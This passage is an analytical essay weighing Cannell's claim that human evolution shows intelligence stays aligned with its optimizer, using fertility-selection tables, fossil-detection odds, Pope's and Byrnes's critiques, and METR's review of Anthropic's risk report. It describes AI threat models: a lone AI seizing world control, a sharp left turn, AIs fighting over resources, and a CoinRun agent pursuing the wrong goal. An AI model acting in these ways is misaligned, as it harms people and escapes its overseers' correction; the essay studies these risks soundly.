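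His reply to low fertility is that selection will correct it. How fast this happens depends on heritability, written h², the share of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences children can inherit. Cannell gives no figure for it, but Price's equation shows what different values would imply. Let z be a person's number of children. Fitness is z divided by its average, so the covariance between z and fitness is the variance of z divided by its mean. For a random count the variance roughly equals the mean, and the ratio is about 1. Only the inherited share carries over to the next generation:

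rise in average family size per generation ≈ h² × Var(z) / mean(z) ≈ h²

With an h² of 0.1, the average family grows by a tenth of a child every generation. The table applies this growth to populations that start at the American or the South Korean fertility rate, assuming nothing else changes. The low point is the size of the smallest generation compared with the first.

| h² | Generations from 1.6 to replacement | Low point | Generations from 0.8 to replacement | Low point |
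|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 24% | 26 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 46% | 13 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 62% | 7 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 73% | 4 | 16% |

Starting from the American fertility rate, the population recovers comfortably through selection at every value of h² shown. If the whole world had South Korean fertility, the outcome would depend heavily on h². At 0.1, a population of 8.2 billion would shrink to about 26 million before recovering, which Cannell would still count as a partial success. At 0.05, it would shrink to about 130,000. His reply is therefore plausible by his own low standard, provided that family size is reasonably heritable and the culture does not change for a few centuries.

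The second condition is harder to meet. A commenter under Cannell's post argued that groups with few children will die out and be replaced by others, for instance in Africa, in Muslim countries or among the Amish. Another replied that selection is now mostly between cultures, and that outside influence can change a culture long before genes adapt. Evidence since then supports the second commenter. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the steepest declines in birth rates in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They fitted trends to 236 countries, and according to Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of the trends point down and none is levelling off. High-fertility groups may still grow as a share of humanity, but their birth rates are not staying fixed while selection acts.

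*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. It assumes that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in a 20-year generation and that one in 10,000 of what people learn passes into lasting culture. This ratio counts learning steps, and the ratio for birth rates is far smaller, though still large. South Korea's fertility rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. If heritability (h²) is 0.2 and a generation lasts 30 years, selection would have added about 0.05 children per woman over the same period. Some of the fall may come from women having children later rather than having fewer.

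Chamie (2025) observes in *The Country with the Lowest Fertility?* that fertility rates that fall below replacement, especially to 1.5 or less, have stayed low over the past several decades. Selection would hardly have had time to reverse them. Culture can also raise fertility, and South Korea's rate has risen by 0.08 since 2023. Selection at the same h² would have needed twelve years to produce that increase.

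## What the human record can show about AI

Human history is only one case, so Cannell needs others to argue that intelligence usually stays aligned with the process that produced it. He looks for them in the geological record.

### Missing ruins

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we should find traces of the ones that died out. He imagines clever dinosaurs that suddenly vanished, the ruins of elephant cities and a whale Atlantis, but nobody has found any such traces.

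How much this shows depends on three numbers. Let n be the number of earlier species on Earth that reached human-like intelligence, f the chance that such a species stops reproducing and dies out, and d the chance that we would have found traces of one that did. If each species' fate is independent of the others', the chance of finding nothing is

(1 − fd)^n

| Earlier species (n) | Chance of detection (d) | Chance of finding nothing if f = 0.5 | Chance of finding nothing if f = 0.05 |
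|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

If there were ten earlier species and a 50% chance of detecting each failure, finding nothing would be about 14 times as likely if failure is rare as if it is common, which would be strong evidence for Cannell's claim. If the chance of detection is only 1%, the ratio drops to about 1.05, and the absence of ruins is almost no evidence.

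Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian hypothesis*, examine whether geologists could detect an industrial civilization that existed millions of years ago. They give no single figure for d, but they conclude that the chance of finding objects or fossilized bodies older than about 4 million years is small. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and geologists can reach only a tiny fraction of the surfaces from that time. All the dinosaurs that ever lived have left a few thousand nearly complete skeletons. A species that lasted only as long as ours has so far might not appear in the fossil record at all.

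Chemical traces are more widespread. Burning fossil fuels changes the mix of carbon isotopes in sediment, and industry adds metals. But the industrial age will probably appear as a layer only a few centimetres thick, and in many respects it will resemble natural climate events. Frank told the University of Rochester that he and Schmidt had seen no evidence of an earlier industrial civilization. Their paper leaves out societies without industry, and probably any purely ocean-based life, so it doesn't bear on a lost civilization of whales. Even if someone found ruins, we might not be able to tell from them whether the builders stopped having children or died of a plague.

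Detection is much better for the last 2.5 million years, from which archaeologists have recovered the remains of Neanderthal and Denisovan cultures. This period is less than 1% of the time complex life has existed on land.

The formula also counts only failures, though the absence of successes is evidence too. A species that became intelligent and kept reproducing should still be here, or should have left more behind than one that stopped early. If ten species had become intelligent and failure were rare, about nine would have flourished. We see no sign of them either, which suggests that n is zero or close to it. In that case, we can't infer anything about f from the missing ruins.

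A commenter under Cannell's post also doubted that the missing ruins show that misalignment is rare, and favoured a mix of two other explanations. Misalignment might be common among intelligent species while intelligence itself is rare. Or intelligence might usually take a species beyond biology, so that such a transition happens only once and humans are the ones going through it.

That leaves humans as the only case. Cannell concedes that an observer selection effect is at work, since only members of a species that has survived so far can ask how often such species survive. If 99 in 100 intelligent species died out, members of the remaining one would still see only success in their own past. Without this effect, a single success would raise the estimated chance of success from one half to two thirds for someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely.

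The effect explains human survival better than it explains the size of the human population, because a species of 100,000 could also contain people who ask the question. A randomly chosen observer is still more likely to belong to a large species than a small one, though. Cannell suggests in a footnote that the effect might even support his claim, because a successful species would probably run many simulations of its own past, making observers like us more common where alignment succeeds. This argument requires taking seriously the idea that we live in a simulation, which is harder to accept than his claim.

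### Do predictions count as evidence?

Several critics answered Cannell with arguments about the future. One wrote that evolution has already lost control of human genes, whose fate now depends on people's choices. People may soon be able to wipe themselves out by accident. They may also edit their genes, or upload their minds to computers, and be pleased with the result even if few or none of the original genes survive.

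Cannell dismissed all of this as speculation about the future. He called it circular to predict doom, conclude from the prediction that evolution failed at alignment, and then use that failure as evidence for doom. He cited Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and revises its confidence in each only in response to new data, not its own forecasts.

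The charge is fair against anyone who argues that alignment is hard by assuming that AI will kill everyone. It doesn't apply to uploading, which some of the critics expected to be part of a good future but still counted as a failure by the standard of gene copies. Some of their evidence was also about the present. One commenter pointed out that if developers could inspect an AI's internal workings and found it plotting to kill them, they would have strong evidence of misalignment before it acted. Cannell agreed that mental states observed now are valid evidence. The commenter then cited transhumanists who say they will give up their biological bodies at the first opportunity.

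TekhneMakre made the same point in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, arguing that people's stated and felt intentions are historical evidence about their intentions. Cannell had said he hoped for "some decoupling eventually" from the command to multiply. He accepted that he was somewhat misaligned with an objective defined by literal DNA molecules, but not completely, because he was about to have a child.

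People's intentions are better evidence of what they want than of what will happen. Cannell noted that opinions from around 1900 would have been little use for predicting 2023, and the commenter who cited acquaintances' views admitted that those views might represent people in AI better than humanity as a whole. But to judge whether evolution produced minds that aim at something else, we need to know what people want.

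The disagreement is over whether human drives serve reproduction only in conditions like those in which they evolved. Cannell answered that those conditions ended about 10,000 years ago and human fitness then exploded. This is evidence that the drives can keep serving reproduction after a large distribution shift. But farmers and factory workers still had bodies and could have children only in the usual way, so their success is a weak guide to what happens when people can live without DNA.

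### DNA or anything that does its work

Cannell also argued that leaving biology behind need not be a failure for evolution. He held that the information in DNA is what matters, and that a civilization of uploaded minds might simulate its ancestors so often that this information multiplied enormously. A commenter objected that if "DNA" is defined loosely enough, almost any future counts as a success for evolution.

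Steven Byrnes doubts that there is a right answer about what evolution's objective was. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he imagines that future doctors replace DNA with XNA, a different molecule that does the same work and resists cancer. This would be a catastrophe if the objective was copies of DNA, but no failure at all if it was copies in any nucleic acid. The human record fits both objectives equally well, because people have never yet been able to choose between DNA and XNA. It fits other objectives just as well, and a comment under Cannell's post added accurate simulations to the list and noted that the list could go on forever.

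AI developers face a similar problem, since good behaviour in training can fit many different goals. But unlike anyone studying evolution, they can say what they wanted, and they can sometimes build tests in which the possible goals call for different actions.

### Technology as a second evolution

Cannell applies his conclusion to AI by comparing the genetic evolution of brains with the technological evolution of artificial general intelligence. He sees two levels in each process. At the lower level, a genome specifies a brain's initial layout and learning rules, and the brain then learns over a lifetime. Similarly, a short piece of code specifies a neural network's layout and learning rule, and the network then learns during training. At the higher level, engineers copy some designs and drop others, much as selection does with genes. Ideas recombine more freely than genes do, because one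 experiment can draw on many earlier papers, so technology evolves far faster. Cannell infers that, to the extent the two processes are alike, AI systems taken together should be about as well aligned with people as humanity has been with its genes.

A commenter replied that organisms become aligned with inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) automatically, because those with more offspring outcompete the rest, whereas nothing automatically pulls an AI towards human ethics. Cannell answered that technology has an automatic pull too, in that successful ideas spread massively. His example was the transformer, the neural network design behind most modern language models. He added that the people choosing among these ideas have values shaped by thousands of years of culture.

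Selection automatically favours whatever gets copied. Genes did well by that standard, so the parallel prediction for AI is that successful designs will become very common. Whether people also do well depends on how closely their welfare tracks what companies fund and customers buy. The values of engineers and customers provide some connection, but Cannell would have to show that it is strong enough, and he can't do that from the history of genes.

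### Averaging over many AIs

Cannell's case for optimism also depends on population size. He argues that a large population is almost always better aligned than its worst or even its median member. In his view, a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every individual is almost completely misaligned, because their separate errors cancel out.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose each AI pushes the world 0.1 units in the direction people want and also adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. For a single AI, the useful push is a tenth the size of the typical error. Averaging over N equally powerful AIs leaves the useful push at 0.1 but shrinks the error. If ρ is the correlation between any two AIs' errors, the ratio of useful push to error becomes

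0.1 / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

| Number of AIs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the errors are independent, 10,000 barely aligned AIs add up to a well-aligned population. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the ratio never rises above 0.2, however many AIs there are. Errors might well correlate among copies of one model or models that different companies train on similar data. Human errors can correlate too, as the simultaneous fall in birth rates across most of the world shows.

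The model's assumption that opposing errors cancel is also optimistic. Two AIs with different goals might fight over resources, and people could be harmed whichever one won.

Cannell makes an exception for a single AI that suddenly takes over the world, where there is no population to average over. He compares this to one medieval person using powerful magic to take control of the world. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on IGF at 50% to 90%, which he acknowledges still leaves a high risk of doom. The estimate is a guess, but it implies a 10% to 50% chance of a bad outcome in roughly the scenario Soares forecast. Cannell considers such a takeover unlikely, partly because engineers select good ideas far more reliably than chance would, which he expects to reduce the variation in how badly designs fail. His answer to Soares therefore depends heavily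 on a forecast about AI development that does not come from human evolution.

### Is evolution the right comparison?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks both sides should drop the analogy with evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that human abilities took off because humans escaped an unusual bottleneck. What an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies, and genes change only slightly from one generation to the next. Humans escaped by passing on some of their learning through culture.

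AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. To copy evolution, they would instead have to give each learner about a billion times as much optimization as the process that designs it, leave it unsupervised, and then delete it. Pope cited OpenAI's work on GPT-4, in which small models using 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power helped predict some aspects of the final model's performance. He still thought progress could speed up suddenly if AI systems began contributing to AI research, but he considered that a different mechanism, which researchers should study directly.

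Pope also objects to the alignment half of the analogy. Soares treats modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Pope replies that each person learns from scratch, so an ancient hunter and a modern office worker are the products of two separate training runs, and their values differ because their training data differed. Unlike Cannell, he accepts that human values are almost totally misaligned with inclusive genetic fitness, but he thinks this is no evidence of how an AI will behave after training.

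Pope's argument also weakens Cannell's optimism, because if evolution is too unlike AI training to serve as a warning, it can't serve as reassurance either. Cannell could reply that his outer process is the whole AI industry rather than a single company's training run, and that the industry resembles evolution in some ways. He would then need evidence about the industry itself, since Pope argues that a broad resemblance isn't enough.

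Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to the details. A comment under Cannell's post uses the human case only to answer anyone who thinks a trained AI cannot possibly be misaligned. In one example from AI research, an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun with a coin at the far end kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin. The human case is harder to dismiss, because humans can understand IGF perfectly well and mostly don't pursue it, whereas a sceptic could say that the agent was too simple to understand the goal.

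To make more specific points, Byrnes replaces evolution with a story in which a minor god called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high IGF. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa, finds that they behave roughly as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are playing video games indoors, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and using hormonal birth control.

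In this story Ev stands for AI programmers, and a human lifetime of learning stands for AI training. The analogy partly answers Pope, because an AI that keeps learning after its release has no clear boundary between training and use. Importantly, humans changed their own circumstances by generating ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them, and each round gave them options that Ev had never tested. Byrnes expects an AI that can do this to surprise its makers in the same way.

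Byrnes says Cannell would tell Ev to be pleased, since humans are numerous and still have children. Byrnes himself thinks there is no answer to whether she should be pleased, because she is fictional and could have had any of several goals. He concludes only that she would be surprised, and that some surprises from a powerful AI could be unpleasant. This conclusion is much weaker than a forecast of extinction, and a large human population does not refute it.

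One objection is that Ev went away for 100,000 years, while people can watch their AI systems, test them in closed environments, examine their internal workings and correct them as they go. Byrnes calls this an important point and says that close supervision would make a considerable difference. He has less faith in testing before release, because an AI that keeps learning will meet situations that no test covered. He also doubts that people will keep up with everything such an AI discovers. Optimists reply that people can judge outcomes they don't know how to produce. Someone who could never create a super-plague can still oppose one, and could pass that preference on to an AI.

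### Evidence from AI itself

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to evolution in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one of their examples, humans evolved a taste for sugar, which supplies energy, and then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. The large human population doesn't answer this example, because the example concerns what people came to want. But the example doesn't show that the mismatch did much damage by Cannell's standard.

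In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that the book relies on stories and analogies and makes too few claims that anyone could test before a catastrophe. Cannell's argument has a similar weakness, because his standard counts almost nothing short of near-extinction as a failure.

Evidence from AI systems doesn't depend on the analogy, but it can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, claimed that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment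 training. It was not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

METR distinguished between good outcomes that come from good aims and those that come from limited power. It was assessing particular AI models, but the distinction also helps in judging Cannell's evidence. People have been able to edit genes for only a few decades and still cannot upload a mind, so nearly all of the human record comes from a time when nobody could have abandoned DNA and gone on living.
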